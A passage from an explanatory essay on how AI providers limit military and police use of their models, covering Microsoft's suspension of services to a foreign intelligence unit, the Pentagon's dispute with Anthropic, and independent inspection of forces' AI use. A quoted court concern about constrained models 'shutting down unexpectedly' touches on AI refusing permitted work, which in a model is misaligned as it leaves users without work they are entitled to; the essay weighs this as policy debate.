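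Microsoft's method is encouraging for sector restrictions. The company could justify action from records of who bought how much storage and what its own employees had written about the work, without listening to any phone calls. A model provider could examine the same kind of evidence about a police supplier in its sales correspondence, support tickets and invoices. This would help only where such records exist, so it would catch a large customer with an account manager more readily than an officer who signed up online.

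But Microsoft had those records all along and made the connection only after journalists told it where to look. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. A whistleblower inside the customer's organization may therefore help a provider detect misuse more than a better classifier would.

Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but kept the rest of its business with the ministry, including cybersecurity work. It could do this because the unit depended on Microsoft's servers. Anthropic could not have done the same to a copy of Claude on a classified network. But Microsoft acted seven weeks after the first report, and according to the Guardian, the unit had apparently moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of that report. Disabling the services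 therefore probably did not stop the surveillance.

Microsoft was also in a stronger position than Anthropic. It is one of the world's largest companies, and it was refusing part of a foreign ministry's business rather than defying its own government. The case shows that a provider can act against an intelligence agency, but it is weak evidence that a start-up could do the same to the Pentagon.

### Who should set the limits

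The best argument for leaving the limits to elected governments is that voters can remove a president and courts can punish an official, but voters can't remove the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company supplying a critical system and keeping control over lawful uses of it, because commanders then can't be sure the system will work. The D.C. Circuit majority also feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Albergotti compares AI companies with the maker of a fighter jet, who warns pilots that the plane is unreliable beyond a certain force but doesn't demand a promise that they will never exceed it.

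This argument depends on the law restraining what AI makes possible. "Any lawful use" is a weak limit if legislators have not yet addressed those capabilities, or if the department can rewrite the relevant policy itself. OpenAI accepts that governments should decide, but it also supports new legislation on military AI, which suggests it does not think current law is enough.

Suppliers can responsibly refuse certain uses of their products without commanding anyone. They offer a product on stated terms, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to do this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. The developer may also know better than the customer where its model fails. A missile maker that declined to certify its product for use near hospitals would be acting responsibly, and few people would say it was trying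 to command the army.

A supplier's refusal is easiest to defend when it has the least effect. In February the Pentagon had several other suppliers, and OpenAI signed on the day Anthropic was expelled, so Anthropic's refusal changed who did the work more than what the military could do. Before that, Claude had been the only such model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and an official admitted that rivals were "just behind" for specialised government work. A supplier in that position can impose real limits, but its refusal looks much more like the veto that Hegseth complained about.

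Neither side's argument solves the problem of finding out what the customer is doing. A ban on domestic surveillance can't be enforced, whether it is in a law or a contract, if nobody can read the prompts. An inspector general, a court or a legislative committee with cleared staff can have powers that a provider lacks, such as demanding the logs, questioning the analysts and checking whether a warrant existed. In Anthropic's case some of the evidence already exists, since Claude Gov's monitor produces risk scores that Anthropic can't see but an authorised inspector might.

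How well such bodies work depends on their access and independence. A legislature controlled by the president's party may not want to investigate, and a committee that relies on what officials tell it can get wrong answers, as Parliament did from West Midlands Police. An inspector with the right to examine the force's computers could have found the Copilot search without asking anyone.

Independent inspection is therefore the most promising of the three approaches for police work. OpenAI can see only what officers do with its own models, and only through some access routes. An inspectorate could identify every model a force's officers use, including those they run themselves, by examining the force's purchases, devices and case files.
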